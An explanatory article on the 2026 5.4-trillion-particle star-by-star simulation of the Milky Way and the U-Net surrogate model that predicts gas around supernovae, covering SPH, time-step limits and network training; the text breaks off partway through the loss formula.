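# The 5.4-Trillion-Particle Simulation of the Milky Way and Its AI Model of Supernovae

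## The 2026 simulation and the terms needed to follow it

A galaxy simulation is a computer calculation that follows a galaxy's stars, gas and dark matter as they move and change over millions of years. In November 2026 Keiya Hirashima of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, Michiko Fujii, a professor of astronomy at the University of Tokyo, and their colleagues presented the most detailed simulation so far of the Milky Way. It represents the galaxy with 5.4 trillion particles, each a simulated lump of stars, gas or dark matter with a mass, a position and a velocity. The team calls the simulation "star-by-star" because each star particle has about the mass of the Sun and so represents roughly one star.

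The occasion was SC26, a large annual supercomputing conference held in Chicago from 15 to 20 November. The paper's title is *Architecture-Agnostic Exascale Star-by-Star Simulation of Our Galaxy*. "Architecture-agnostic" describes code that runs well on processors of different designs, and the team ran the same code on three supercomputers with processors from different makers. According to the paper, the simulation has about 10,000 times as many particles as other leading ones, a figure Gough (2026) quotes in *AI Helps Three Powerful Supercomputers Simulate The Milky Way In Extraordinary Detail*. Much of the difficulty in reaching that number comes from supernovae, the explosions of massive stars, because the gas around them changes so quickly. The team uses a neural network for that part of the simulation.

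The paper was a finalist for the 2026 Gordon Bell Prize, according to the Japanese astronomy publisher AstroArts in *世界最高分解能の天の川銀河シミュレーションに成功* ("Success with the world's highest-resolution Milky Way simulation"). The Association for Computing Machinery gives this prize each year for outstanding work in high-performance computing. The 2026 prize went to a ten-member team from Chinese institutions for a calculation in quantum chemistry, as Swayne (2026) reports in *10-Member Team Drawn from Chinese Institutions Wins 2026 Gordon Bell Prize*. Because the prize is for computing, being a finalist is evidence of the code's speed and scale, but much weaker evidence that the simulated galaxy resembles the real one.

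PHEASANT is best taken as the name of the team behind the simulation, although press reports use it for three different things. Kwiatkowski (2026), in *Droga Mleczna gwiazda po gwieździe. Symulacja łączy trzy superkomputery*, a Polish article based on the University of Tokyo's release, uses it for the simulation, and Gough uses it for the AI model. AstroArts, which also worked from the university's announcement, uses it for a collaboration across astrophysics, deep learning and high-performance computing, led by Hirashima and Fujii. AstroArts's usage is better supported, because a video of one of the team's earlier simulations, with 3.4 billion particles, is credited to the "Pheasant Collaboration". The code had a separate name, ASURA-FDPS-ML, in its 2025 version.

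### A galaxy and the cycle of its gas

The Milky Way has more than 100 billion stars. Most of them, including the Sun, orbit in a flat disc about 30,000 parsecs across (a parsec, or pc, is about 3.26 light-years), and young, bright stars trace spiral arms within it. At the Sun's distance from the centre, one orbit takes a little over 200 million years. The gas between the stars is mostly hydrogen and helium, with a small share of heavier elements. Within the disc, its temperature ranges from ten or twenty degrees above absolute zero in cold clouds to more than a million degrees in thin bubbles.

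A halo of dark matter surrounds the disc and extends many times farther out. Dark matter gives off no light, so astronomers infer its presence from its gravity alone. It makes up most of the galaxy's mass, and the outer disc rotates too fast to hold together without its pull. A simulation that left out the halo would get the motion of everything else wrong, so a large share of the particles in any such simulation represent dark matter.

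Stars form where a cloud of gas becomes cold and dense enough to collapse under its own gravity. They usually form in groups, often in the spiral arms. A star fuses light elements into heavier ones in its core, and its mass determines how long its fuel lasts. The Sun has enough for about ten billion years in total. A star that begins with more than about eight solar masses (eight times the mass of the Sun) runs out of fuel within a few million to a few tens of millions of years. Its core then collapses and its outer layers fly off in an explosion called a supernova. Such a star has little time to drift away from its birthplace, so it tends to explode near other massive stars that will soon explode too.

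The explosion drives a shell of hot gas outwards at thousands of kilometres per second. As the shell grows, it sweeps up the gas around it, heats it, and mixes in the oxygen, iron and other elements that the star made. Supernova feedback is the heat, momentum and new elements that exploding stars give to the surrounding gas. A blast can prevent star formation by scattering a cloud that was about to form stars, or trigger it by squeezing a neighbouring cloud until it collapses. When several stars explode close together, Kwiatkowski explains, they create enormous bubbles of hot gas, which set off further star formation and push material out of the disc. Some of that material later cools and falls back. New stars form from gas that contains elements made by earlier stars, which is how the Earth got most of its oxygen and iron.

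The team wants to know how this cycle shapes the whole galaxy. Fujii describes the aim as understanding how events on the scale of single stars connect with the larger structure of the Milky Way. That means tracking gas as it moves between disc and halo, and the elements as they spread. RIKEN's *A 300-Billion-Particle Milky Way Simulation Achieved with AI × Fugaku*, which announced the 2025 version, adds two aims, understanding the structure of the spiral arms and the origin of the materials that formed the Solar System and life.

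Telescopes alone cannot answer these questions. The cycle takes far longer than anyone can watch, and astronomers observe the Milky Way from inside its disc, so they only see it edge-on. With a simulated galaxy, they can look down on the disc from above and run time forward. If its particles are as light as stars, they can also compare it with observations at the level of individual stars, which AstroArts names as one of the main hopes for the work.

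Astronomers have simulated whole galaxies for decades without modelling single stars. The case for modelling them rests on the clustering of supernovae. A bubble that bursts out of the disc depends on which stars exploded, where, and how soon after one another. In the coarser simulations that Gough describes, the smallest particle stands for a group of stars with a total mass of about 100 Suns, which averages out the behaviour of individual stars. Gough also cautions that particles of one solar mass are still a proxy for the stellar population. Real stars range from less than a tenth of the Sun's mass to more than a hundred times it, so "star-by-star" describes how fine the simulation is and doesn't mean that it copies every actual star.

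The task is hard because the simulation must cover a wide range of sizes and times. Fujii's (2025) slides for a public lecture, *星一つ一つまで再現した銀河形成シミュレーションへ向けて* ("Towards galaxy formation simulations that reproduce every single star"), give the size of the galaxy as about 10,000 parsecs, and that of star clusters, star-forming regions and supernovae as one to a few tens of parsecs. These lengths differ by a factor of about a thousand. According to the Max Planck Institute for Astrophysics' *AI vs. supercomputers, Round 1*, a simulation has to follow changes over just a few hundred years to capture the first expansion of a supernova shell. The disc takes about a million times as long to turn once.

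### How a computer moves a galaxy forward

A computer cannot move particles continuously, so it moves them in small jumps. The stretch of simulated time that one jump covers is the time step, written Δt. In each step the computer works out the acceleration **a** of every particle from the present positions, and then updates the velocity **v** and the position **x**:

**v**(new) = **v**(old) + **a** Δt

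**x**(new) = **x**(old) + **v**(new) Δt

It then repeats the procedure from the new positions. Working codes use more careful versions of this rule so that small errors do not build up.

For stars and dark matter the acceleration comes from gravity alone. The method that moves particles under their mutual gravity is called N-body, where N is the number of particles. Newton's law gives the acceleration of particle *i* as a sum over all the others:

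**a**ᵢ = G Σⱼ mⱼ (**x**ⱼ − **x**ᵢ) / |**x**ⱼ − **x**ᵢ|³

Here G is the gravitational constant and mⱼ is the mass of particle *j*. Each particle pulls on every other, so a direct sum over N particles needs about N² terms, or roughly 3 × 10²⁵ for 5.4 trillion particles. A machine that performs two billion billion operations a second would need more than five months for a single step, even if each term took only one operation (it takes a few dozen). Large simulations therefore add up the pulls of nearby particles one by one, but treat a distant clump of particles as a single heavy one. This loses little accuracy because the exact arrangement of a distant clump hardly affects its pull.

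Gas needs more than gravity, since it also has pressure. The team uses smoothed-particle hydrodynamics, or SPH, which treats gas as particles and averages over neighbours to find its density and pressure. The density at particle *i* is

ρᵢ = Σⱼ mⱼ W(|**x**ᵢ − **x**ⱼ|, h)

where W is a weight that is largest for the closest neighbours and falls to zero beyond a distance set by h, the smoothing length. Where particles crowd together the sum is large and the gas is dense. Density and temperature together give the pressure, and where the pressure is higher on one side of a particle than on the other, the difference adds to its acceleration. The code must also account for the heat that gas gains from stars and loses by radiation, and turn gas into star particles where the gas is cold and dense enough. The averaging has a cost: it blurs any structure smaller than the region that the neighbours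 fill. Lighter particles make that region smaller, and this is the main reason for wanting more of them.

Adding particles to capture finer detail increases the work more than proportionally. The computer treats acceleration as constant over each time step. A step of thousands of years is fine for the quiet gas between the stars, where little changes in that time, but near a recent supernova it would carry gas far past the point where it should have slowed down or struck something. Finer detail brings denser and faster-changing gas into the simulation, which requires shorter steps and therefore more of them. In the same lecture slides, Fujii remarked that simulating a bigger piece of the universe at a fixed resolution is comparatively easy, while simulating one galaxy at high resolution is the hard problem that everybody would like to solve.

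### Replacing the costliest part with a prediction

A conventional simulation calculates the gas around a supernova directly, in short steps, which Kwiatkowski puts at around 100 years each. Hirashima's network takes the gas around a star that is about to explode and predicts how that gas will be distributed 100,000 years later, so one prediction replaces about a thousand steps. Such a network is called a surrogate model. Researchers train it on the results of calculations that take a lot of computing time, then use it to predict the results of new ones instead of running them.

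Simulations with heavier particles cannot resolve the blast, so they have long used a simpler shortcut, a formula called a sub-grid model that adds heat or momentum to the gas wherever a star explodes. A surrogate model stays closer to the physics because its prediction depends on the clouds and gaps around each exploding star. It is still an approximation, and every explosion introduces its errors into the simulated galaxy. Only a comparison with direct calculations can show how large those errors are.

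Even with this saving, the simulation is far too big for one computer. Storing just the mass, position and velocity of 5.4 trillion particles takes about 300 terabytes of memory, at eight bytes per number. A supercomputer divides the load among its nodes, which are separate computers, each with its own memory and processors, connected by fast links. For the 2025 version, the team used about 150,000 nodes, almost the whole of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Typically, each node handles the particles in one region of space. But gravity acts across the entire galaxy and gas drifts between regions, so the nodes have to exchange data at every step, and waiting for that data slows the simulation.

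The largest supercomputers are called "exascale" because they can perform at least 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second, or one exaflop. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has a top speed of about two exaflops, according to the laboratory's *Largest ever universe simulation up for supercomputing's highest prize* (2025). The team ran its 2026 code on Frontier, on Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, and on JUPITER at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany.

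The project reached this size in about three years. In 2023, Hirashima and colleagues published their first network for predicting how supernova gas spreads. In July 2025, they reported the first galaxy simulation with such a network built in, which RIKEN's *AI vs Supercomputers round 1* (2025) describes. *The First Star-by-star N-body/Hydrodynamics Simulation of Our Galaxy* (Hirashima, Fujii and colleagues, 2025) presented the version with 300 billion particles in November 2025, and the version with 5.4 trillion came a year later.

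## Choosing the particle mass and finding the time step it demands

The particle mass the team chooses before a run determines how many particles the galaxy needs and limits how far the simulation can advance in each time step. The scientific reason for choosing a small mass is that properly judging the effects of supernovae takes particles of about one solar mass, according to Hirashima, Moriwaki and colleagues (2025), in *大規模並列計算とAIで実現する Star-by-star銀河シミュレーションの高速化* ("Speeding up star-by-star galaxy simulations with massively parallel computing and AI"), and conventional codes were still using particles of about 1,000 solar masses.

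The particle count follows by division. A galaxy model has a total mass M of dark matter, stars and gas, and each kind of particle has its own mass m, so the number of particles is

N = M(dark matter)/m(dark matter) + M(stars)/m(stars) + M(gas)/m(gas)

For the largest run of the 2025 version, Hirashima and colleagues used these values:

| Component | Total mass (solar masses) | Mass of one particle (solar masses) | Particles |
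|---|---|---|---|
| Dark matter | 1.1 trillion | 6 | 180 billion |
| Stars | 54 billion | 0.75 | 72 billion |
| Gas | 37 billion | 0.75 | 49 billion |

The sum is 300 billion. The gas mass in the table is the particle count multiplied by the particle mass. Hirashima and colleagues describe the model as having only 12 billion solar masses of gas, which would need 16 billion particles. They also mention some gas in the halo, which may account for the difference.

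Dark matter accounts for 60 per cent of the particles even though each of its particles is eight times as heavy as a star particle. With particles of 0.75 solar masses, it would need almost 1.5 trillion. Heavier particles are acceptable here because dark matter has no pressure and forms no stars, so it mainly supplies a smooth gravitational pull in the model. But a heavy particle tugs on the lighter ones that pass close to it, and over many orbits these tugs can stir up a thin disc that should stay calm. A ratio of eight is modest compared with the team's earlier model of a dwarf galaxy, for which Hirashima (2026), in *Star-by-star simulations of the Milky Way accelerated by AI surrogate modeling*, lists 4,000 solar masses per dark matter particle and four per gas particle.

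In practice, the particle mass also depends on how many particles the computer can hold. Each node of Fugaku has 32 gigabytes of memory, which left room for about two million particles, or 298 billion across 148,896 nodes. Once the team had fixed the mass of the galaxy and the eight-to-one ratio, a star particle could not be much lighter than 0.75 solar masses. On smaller machines, they simulated the same galaxy with star particles of between about one and 21 solar masses.

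The 2026 run has 18 times as many particles as the 2025 model. If its galaxy has the same total mass, about 1.2 trillion Suns, the average particle has 0.22 solar masses, down from four in 2025. If the eight-to-one mass ratio is also unchanged, dark matter particles would have about 0.33 solar masses, and star and gas particles about 0.04. These are estimates scaled from the 2025 model, not masses the team reported for 2026. They are hard to reconcile with the usual description of the work as star-by-star, because an object needs about 0.08 solar masses to be a star. Gough describes star-by-star particles as having one solar mass each. For that to be true in a galaxy of this mass, nearly all of the added particles would have to be dark matter, each lighter than a star particle.

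### A galaxy in balance at the start

The particles need positions and velocities before the first step. For the 2025 version, the team generated them with AGAMA (Action-based Galaxy Modelling Architecture), a software library that Eugene Vasiliev published in 2019 for building model galaxies in equilibrium. If the particles were instead placed randomly in a disc with roughly the right speeds, the disc would start to collapse or puff up at once and would take the early stages of the simulation to settle.

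An action here is a number that stays constant as a star orbits. One action measures how far the star swings in and out, another measures how far it moves up and down through the disc, and a third is its angular momentum. A distribution function gives the number of stars with each combination of actions. Because each star's actions stay constant, the population keeps its overall shape as the stars move, so a galaxy drawn at random from such a function starts in balance. The team drew both the dark matter and the star particles this way.

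Gas needs separate treatment because two streams of gas, unlike two groups of stars, cannot pass through each other. The team used the galaxy's gravity to calculate the disc thickness at which pressure holds the gas up against the vertical pull, and the rotation speed that keeps the gas from falling inwards.

Hirashima and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters to match Paul McMillan's 2017 estimate of how mass is distributed in the Milky Way. In the inner halo, the density of dark matter is inversely proportional to distance from the centre, and it falls more steeply farther out. The disc's surface density (the mass above and below each square parsec) falls exponentially with distance from the centre, and the disc's characteristic thickness is about a tenth of its characteristic radius. Particles are therefore concentrated in the centre and the midplane, which makes them harder to divide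 among the nodes.

No single node could hold the whole initial galaxy, so the team modified AGAMA to let each node generate the particles in its own region at the start of the run.

All this makes it an isolated disc galaxy, one that starts with its disc already in place and has no neighbours. Other projects start from the nearly uniform matter of the early universe and let galaxies form, which is closer to the real history but gives less control over the resulting galaxy. The team set the simulated galaxy's mass and rotation to match the Milky Way's, but its clouds, bubbles and outflows have to arise from the calculation, so those are the features that can test the physics when compared with the real galaxy.

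### What one star particle stands for

All 72 billion star particles in the 2025 starting disc have the same mass, 0.75 times the Sun's, so they don't represent individual stars, whose masses vary.

RIKEN (2025) described this version as representing more than 100 billion individual stars, which is more than its number of star particles. Most stars are red dwarfs, and the average star has around half the Sun's mass, so 54 billion solar masses correspond to somewhat over 100 billion real stars. Each particle therefore represents about one and a half stars on average.

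This averaging hardly matters for the old stars of the disc, which affect the rest of the galaxy almost entirely through gravity, but it matters a great deal for the few massive stars that will explode. As a rule of thumb, a newborn group of stars produces one supernova for every 100 solar masses. A particle of 100 solar masses includes about one future supernova on average, so a code can let each particle explode once. With particles of 0.75 solar masses, fewer than one in a hundred should ever explode, so the code needs a way to determine which ones and when. The team's code uses a stellar evolution model to identify the stars due to explode during the next step. In Hirashima's outline of the dwarf-galaxy model, the star particles have masses "down to" four solar masses, which suggests that the masses vary from star to star in that model.

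Two further approximations limit what "individual" can mean. The first concerns gravity at close range. Hirashima and colleagues calculate the pull between particles *i* and *j* as

F = G mᵢ mⱼ r / (r² + εᵢ² + εⱼ²)^(3/2)

where r is the distance between them and each ε is a softening length, which depends on the particle's type and mass. When r is much larger than ε, this is Newton's law. When r is much smaller, the force drops towards zero instead of growing without limit, which prevents two particles that happen to meet from flinging each other across the galaxy. It also rules out tight pairs of stars, although a large share of real stars have a close companion.

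SPH also approximates the gas by averaging over neighbouring gas particles, typically about 100 in this code, so the smallest clump of gas with a meaningful density is about 75 solar masses. The simulation therefore resolves stars more finely than the gas from which they form.

### Ten thousand times as many particles as what?

The team claims about 10,000 times as many particles as state-of-the-art simulations, but that ratio depends on which simulations count. In 2025, Hirashima and colleagues listed competing simulations, all of isolated disc galaxies with gas. The most detailed simulation of a galaxy with the Milky Way's mass was by Alexander Richings and colleagues in 2022, with star and gas particles of 400 solar masses each. The simulation with the most particles was by Ulrich Steinwandel and colleagues in 2024, but it modelled a galaxy about a sixth as massive as the Milky Way.

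Other kinds of simulation have far more particles. According to AstroArts, a gravity-only model of the Milky Way by Jeroen Bédorf and colleagues reached 51 billion in 2014, and 240 billion in tests of the code's speed. Cosmological simulations, which follow a large part of the universe, are bigger still. *Cosmological Hydrodynamics at Exascale* (2025) presents Frontier-E, a cosmological simulation that includes gas and has four trillion particles. In October 2026, Argonne National Laboratory announced two runs on Aurora with 13.4 trillion dark matter particles each (Liu, 2026, *“极光”超算完成两次规模最大宇宙学模拟*, "Aurora supercomputer completes the two largest cosmological simulations").

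| Simulation | What it models | Particles | 5.4 trillion divided by that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richings and colleagues, 2022 | Galaxy of about the Milky Way's mass, with gas | 200 million | 27,000 |
| Steinwandel and colleagues, 2024 | Smaller galaxy, with gas | 640 million | 8,400 |
| Bédorf and colleagues, 2014 | Milky Way, gravity only | 51 billion | 106 |
| The team's own 2025 version | Milky Way, with gas | 300 billion | 18 |
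| Frontier-E, 2025 | Large part of the universe, with gas | 4 trillion | 1.4 |
| Argonne runs, 2026 | Large part of the universe, dark matter only | 13.4 trillion | 0.4 |

A factor of 10,000 implies a baseline of about 540 million particles, and the nearest entry is Steinwandel's, with 640 million. That simulation also fits the 2025 claim by Hirashima and colleagues of about 500 times as many particles as the state of the art, since 300 billion divided by 640 million is 470. So the comparison is almost certainly with the largest conventional simulation of a single galaxy with gas. The factor would be even larger if the comparison were with simulations of galaxies as heavy as the Milky Way. But the baseline leaves out the team's own previous record. The 2025 version had already achieved most of the 10,000-fold gain, and the 2026 version added a further factor of 18.

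Leaving out the cosmological runs is reasonable, because a simulation's detail depends on the volume its particles fill as well as on their number. The Argonne runs cover a region 28.6 billion light-years wide. At the average density of matter in the universe, each of their particles has a mass of about two billion suns, so a galaxy like the Milky Way would be made of about 600 particles. Those runs are used to study how matter clusters across the universe, which doesn't require simulating stars. The 2026 Milky Way simulation has fewer particles than the largest simulation, but all of them are in one galaxy.

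Leaving out the gravity-only runs takes more justification, since Bédorf's model was of the same galaxy. The reason lies in the time step.

### How long one step can be

In a code that calculates gas directly, the longest safe step follows from the Courant-Friedrichs-Lewy rule, or CFL condition. A time step must be too short for a signal to cross one fluid element, which in SPH is roughly the space belonging to one particle:

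Δt ≤ C L / c

Here L is the width of the element, c is the speed of the signal, and C is a safety factor below one. In gas at rest, c is the speed of sound, because pressure changes travel as sound waves. The rule is needed because a particle responds only to nearby particles in each update. If a pressure wave could cross several particles in one step, gas that should have started to move would stay put, and the error would grow with each step until the densities and temperatures were meaningless.

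The width L depends on the particle mass m and on the gas density ρ. A particle occupies a volume of m/ρ, so

L = (m/ρ)^(1/3)

If each particle has one solar mass and the cloud holds one solar mass of gas per cubic parsec, L is one parsec. That density is about 40 hydrogen atoms per cubic centimetre, which is high for the space between stars but ordinary for the clouds in which massive stars explode.

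The signal speed near a supernova follows from the energy of the explosion. A typical supernova releases 10⁵¹ ergs, or 10⁴⁴ joules, nearly as much as the Sun will radiate in its whole life. When a conventional SPH code sets off an explosion, it can hand this energy as heat to the nearest gas particles. If there are 100 of them, the energy per unit of mass is u = E/(100 m), and the speed of sound in the heated gas is

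c = √(γ(γ − 1)u)

where γ is 5/3 for a simple gas of single atoms. With particles of one solar mass this gives about 750 kilometres per second and a temperature above 20 million degrees. Hirashima and colleagues round the speed to 1,000 kilometres per second.

A signal at that speed crosses one parsec in about 1,000 years. Hirashima takes a tenth of the relevant timescale as the typical step, which gives 100 years. This order-of-magnitude estimate is supported by the team's conventional runs of their own code, in which a supernova cut the step to 200 years. They want to follow the galaxy for a billion years, which takes ten million steps of 100 years each.

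### Why lighter particles need so many more steps

Making the particles lighter shortens the step twice over. A lighter particle occupies less space, so a signal crosses it sooner. This effect alone makes the step proportional to m^(1/3). But the explosion energy stays the same, and 100 lighter particles contain fewer grams of gas to absorb it. Each gram gets hotter. The energy per unit of mass grows as 1/m, and the speed of sound, which varies as its square root, grows as m^(−1/2). Dividing the width by the speed gives

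Δt ∝ m^(1/3) / m^(−1/2) = m^(1/3 + 1/2) = m^(5/6)

at a given density, which is the power that Hirashima and colleagues state. It is close to one, so the step shrinks almost as fast as the particle mass.

If the time step is 100 years at one solar mass, a simulation with particles of 400 solar masses, like Richings's, could take steps of about 15,000 years. Reducing the particle mass from 400 solar masses to one requires 400 times as many particles and about 150 times as many steps, so the total work grows by a factor of about 60,000. AstroArts likewise notes that doubling a supercomputer's performance doesn't double the resolution. Under the 5/6 rule, halving the particle mass takes about 3.6 times as much work, so a machine twice as fast can reduce the particle mass by only about a third.

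The coarse simulation can take long steps only because it misrepresents the explosion. It spreads the same energy over 100 particles of 400 solar masses each, which heats the gas to only about 60,000 degrees. Dense gas at that temperature radiates its heat away quickly, so much of the energy is lost before it can push the surrounding gas. *Surrogate Modeling for Supernova Feedback toward Star-by-star Simulations of Milky-Way-sized Galaxies* (Hirashima, Moriwaki and colleagues, 2024), a set of slides on an early version of the method, compared fine and coarse simulations of single explosions and found that the coarse ones could not resolve the blast wave. Simulating the physics that the team wants to capture therefore requires the short step.

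The 5/6 power holds only while the heated gas keeps getting lighter along with the particles. A real explosion has to move at least the several solar masses of debris from the star itself, so once 100 particles weigh less than that, the speed stops rising and only the one-third power remains. The team uses the one-third power to estimate how much computation a conventional run would need at higher resolution. For 2,000 times as many particles, it gives about 13 times as many steps, while the 5/6 power gives more than 500 times as many.

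### Giving each particle its own step

Very little of the galaxy needs steps of 100 years. A cube of gas 60 parsecs on a side, at the density used above, contains 216,000 particles of one solar mass, less than a millionth of the 300 billion. Moving the entire galaxy in steps of 100 years because of one such cube would waste an enormous amount of computation, and astronomers found a way to avoid this decades ago.

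With individual time steps, each particle has a step suited to its surroundings, and the code updates it only when that step is over. Most codes restrict the steps to a series of values, each half the previous one, so that all the particles regularly reach the same time together. Suppose the quiet gas takes steps of 12,800 years and the gas in the cube takes steps of 100 years. During one long step, the code updates all 300 billion particles once and the 216,000 in the cube another 127 times. This adds some 27 million updates, or about 0.01 per cent. If all particles shared the short step, the total would be 38 trillion updates.

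On one computer, the saving is close to this estimate, but on thousands of nodes it largely disappears because moving particles is only part of the work in a step. The gravity of the whole galaxy still acts on the 216,000 particles, so the code has to predict the positions of all the others, including those not due for an update. It then has to rebuild the tree, the data structure that sorts particles into clumps for the gravity calculation, and the nodes have to exchange the results. According to Hirashima and colleagues, this overhead takes about as long as updating every particle, so a step that moves a millionth of the galaxy takes nearly as long as one that moves all of it.

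A rough formula shows why more processors do not help. With p processors and n particles due for an update, a step takes about

t = n × t(update)/p + t(communication)

Adding processors shrinks the first term but not the second, which tends to grow as more nodes take part. When n is 300 billion, the first term dominates, so extra processors help. When n is 216,000, a single Fugaku node can hold all the active particles, and the other 148,895 do little except update their predictions and wait. Graphics processors have the same problem, since they are fast only when processing many particles at once.

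GADGET-4, a widely used galaxy code, stops gaining efficiency at around 1,000 processor cores, according to published test results that Hirashima, Moriwaki and colleagues reproduced in their 2024 slides. Another code, GIZMO, got no faster beyond about 2,000 cores in a test with a galaxy the size of the Milky Way. The team used more than seven million cores of Fugaku for its 2025 run, so a code that gets no faster beyond 2,000 would leave over 99.9 per cent of them without useful work. According to the abstract by Hirashima, Moriwaki and colleagues, short-lived events such as supernovae increase both calculation and communication several-hundredfold.

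### The billion-particle barrier

The team argues that this is why conventional simulations of galaxies with gas have stayed below a billion particles. In slides for a conference talk, Fujii gives a billion as the maximum for N-body/SPH simulations. Astronomers have therefore had to choose between modeling a galaxy like the Milky Way with particles of 100 solar masses or more, and modeling a dwarf galaxy with a hundredth of the Milky Way's mass almost star by star. Three codes, GADGET, GIZMO and AREPO, calculate the gas in different ways but run into the same limit, so a flaw in any one of them is unlikely to be the cause.

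The gravity-only simulations are better evidence for the team's explanation. Stars and dark matter have no pressure, so the CFL condition does not apply to them and their time steps can stay long. Bédorf's 2014 simulation had 51 billion particles, 80 times as many as Steinwandel's simulation with gas had a decade later on newer computers. If memory or the computation of gravity were the limit, Bédorf's simulation would have reached it first. This also answers the question about the 10,000-fold comparison, because a gravity-only Milky Way is much easier to calculate and contains no supernova feedback.

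The barrier arises when a simulation includes gas, has particles light enough to resolve individual explosions, and is large enough to need many thousands of processors. Frontier-E has gas and four trillion particles, but it spreads them over a volume large enough to compare with surveys of the whole sky and handles key small-scale processes with sub-grid models, so it never has to follow the first centuries of a blast inside a single cloud.

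To get past it, the team gave up individual time steps and moved all particles together, by 2,000 years at a time in the 2025 version. Every step then involves the whole galaxy, so all the nodes have enough work between exchanges of data. For most of the gas, 2,000 years is short enough. At a density of one solar mass per cubic parsec and a sound speed of ten kilometres per second, typical of warm gas in the disc, the CFL estimate allows a step of nearly 10,000 years. The hot gas in an old supernova bubble may have a high sound speed, but at a thousandth of an atom per cubic centimetre, a particle of one solar mass is more than 30 parsecs wide, so the limit is still over 3,000 years. The 2,000-year step is too long only for gas that is both very hot and dense, as it is just after a star explodes inside a cloud.

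## Training a network to predict the gas around a supernova

The team builds the surrogate model by calculating several hundred explosions directly, then training a network on the results. Gough gives no details of the network's design in the 2026 version, so the best guide to how it works is the 2025 version and the papers that led to it.

### The training explosions

Each training simulation begins with a ball of gas with a mass of one million Suns and a radius of 60 parsecs, divided into particles of one solar mass. The gas starts with the same density everywhere but with turbulent motions, which differ from one simulation to the next. The code then follows the ball for one free-fall time, the time it would take to collapse under its own gravity if nothing held it up:

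t(free fall) = √(3π / (32 G ρ))

That is just under eight million years for this mass and radius. Meanwhile, the turbulence gathers the gas into dense filaments with thin gaps between them, much like those in a star-forming cloud.

The star explodes at the cloud's centre of mass. The code adds 10⁵¹ ergs of heat to the 100 nearest gas particles and directly calculates what follows, using timesteps as short as the CFL condition requires. A snapshot from just before the explosion and another from 100,000 years later make one training example. *ASURA-FDPS-ML* (Hirashima, Moriwaki and colleagues, 2024) used 400 such simulations, 300 for training and 100 for testing.

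The researchers simulated the same explosion with particles of 0.1, one and 10 solar masses, and chose one solar mass. The shell's energy, momentum, speed and mass were nearly the same at one solar mass as at 0.1, so lighter particles would have required more computation for little extra accuracy. They chose a period of 100,000 years because it is about a tenth of the free-fall time in the densest star-forming gas they expected, which has 1,000 atoms per cubic centimetre, so gravity has little effect on the cold gas in that time.

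The clouds differ far more in structure than in average density. In the team's first set of 300 simulations, the mean density ranged from 41 to 65 hydrogen atoms per cubic centimetre, with a standard deviation of four. Hirashima and colleagues give a range of 40 to 60 for the training clouds in their 2024 slides. Density varies much more within a single cloud, and can exceed 300 atoms per cubic centimetre within five parsecs of the star.

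These direct simulations are the standard for judging the network, but they are also simplified. Every explosion has the same energy, and no star heats the cloud beforehand, although a real massive star heats the gas around it with ultraviolet light for millions of years before it explodes. The simulations also skip the first stage of the blast, when a few solar masses of debris fly freely outwards. According to Hirashima and colleagues, resolving that stage would require particles 10 to 100 times lighter than the debris.

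### From particles to a grid

The network needs its input on a regular grid, but SPH particles can be anywhere. So the team takes a cube of gas 60 parsecs on a side, with the star at its centre, and divides it into 64 × 64 × 64 cells, each 0.94 parsecs wide. At the densities of the training clouds, there is roughly one particle per cell.

The value of a quantity f in cell *i* is a weighted sum over the 64 nearest particles:

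fᵢ = Σⱼ (mⱼ/ρⱼ) fⱼ W(rᵢⱼ, h)

Here mⱼ/ρⱼ is the volume of particle *j*, and W is the kind of weight SPH uses to calculate density. The combined weights (mⱼ/ρⱼ) W should add up to one, but they often don't where particles are unevenly spread. If they added up to 0.8, gas at a uniform 100 degrees would appear to be at 80. The team corrects this by dividing the result by the sum of the weights, but leaves the density uncorrected because the density grid has to preserve how the particles are spread.

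The network predicts the density, temperature, and three velocity components of the gas in each cell. It does not predict the gas's chemical make-up, so another part of the code has to track the oxygen and iron from the explosion.

The team converts the temperature and density to logarithms, because temperatures in the cube can differ by a factor of a million and the network learns by reducing squared errors. Suppose it predicts 11 million degrees for gas at 10 million, and 100 degrees for gas at 10. The first prediction is 10 per cent too high, while the second is ten times the true value. But the squared errors are 10¹² and 8,100, so training would practically ignore the second. With base-10 logarithms, the errors become 0.04 and 1, and their squares 0.002 and 1.

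Velocities need one more step because gas on opposite sides of an explosion moves in opposite directions, so some velocities are negative, and negative numbers have no real logarithm. The team splits each velocity component into two grids. One holds the logarithm of the speed wherever the gas moves in the positive direction and zero elsewhere, and the other does the same for the negative direction. Gas moving at 100 kilometres per second towards negative *x* has a value of 0 in the first grid and 2 in the second. The three velocity components make six grids, and density and temperature bring the total to eight.

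The formula gives zero both for gas moving at one unit of speed in a given direction and for gas not moving in that direction, because the logarithm of one is zero. If the unit is a kilometre per second, this error is tiny compared with the speed of a supernova shell.

### How the network turns one grid into another

The team uses a U-Net, a design that Olaf Ronneberger and colleagues introduced in 2015 to outline biological cells in microscope images. It consists mainly of convolutions. A convolution calculates a new value for each grid cell by multiplying each old value in a small block around it by a weight and adding the results. In a typical three-dimensional network the block is 3 × 3 × 3 cells, so with eight input grids there are 216 weights. The network applies the same set of weights, called a filter, at every position. One filter might produce large values at the edges of dense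 filaments, and another where gas is moving apart. A network has many filters, and each produces a grid for the next layer.

Between convolutions, the network applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without it, the stacked convolutions would amount to a single weighted sum, which could not reproduce how a blast stops at a dense wall of gas but continues through a gap.

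A block of three cells spans less than three parsecs, but the gas 10 parsecs from the star is affected by everything the blast hits on the way there. The first half of the U-Net therefore shrinks the grids in stages, from 64 cells on a side to 32, then 16 and so on. After three halvings, a cell is 7.5 parsecs wide and a block of three spans more than 22. The second half enlarges the grids back to 64 cells on a side.

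Shrinking the grids blurs the positions of thin filaments, so the network also copies the grids from each stage of the first half to the stage of the same size in the second. The final prediction can then combine the broad layout of the cloud with its fine detail. Diagrams of the network are U-shaped, with the first half going down and the second coming up.

This design does not include the laws of gravity, pressure or radiation. Researchers can build such laws into the training by penalising predictions that break them, which produces a physics-informed network. Hirashima and colleagues decided against this because a galaxy simulation combines many interacting equations, and because physics-informed networks still have to advance in small steps, which the team wanted to avoid.

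Training begins with arbitrary weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the prediction is from the direct simulation. The loss here is the mean squared error:

L = (1/8N) Σ (predicted value − simulated value)²

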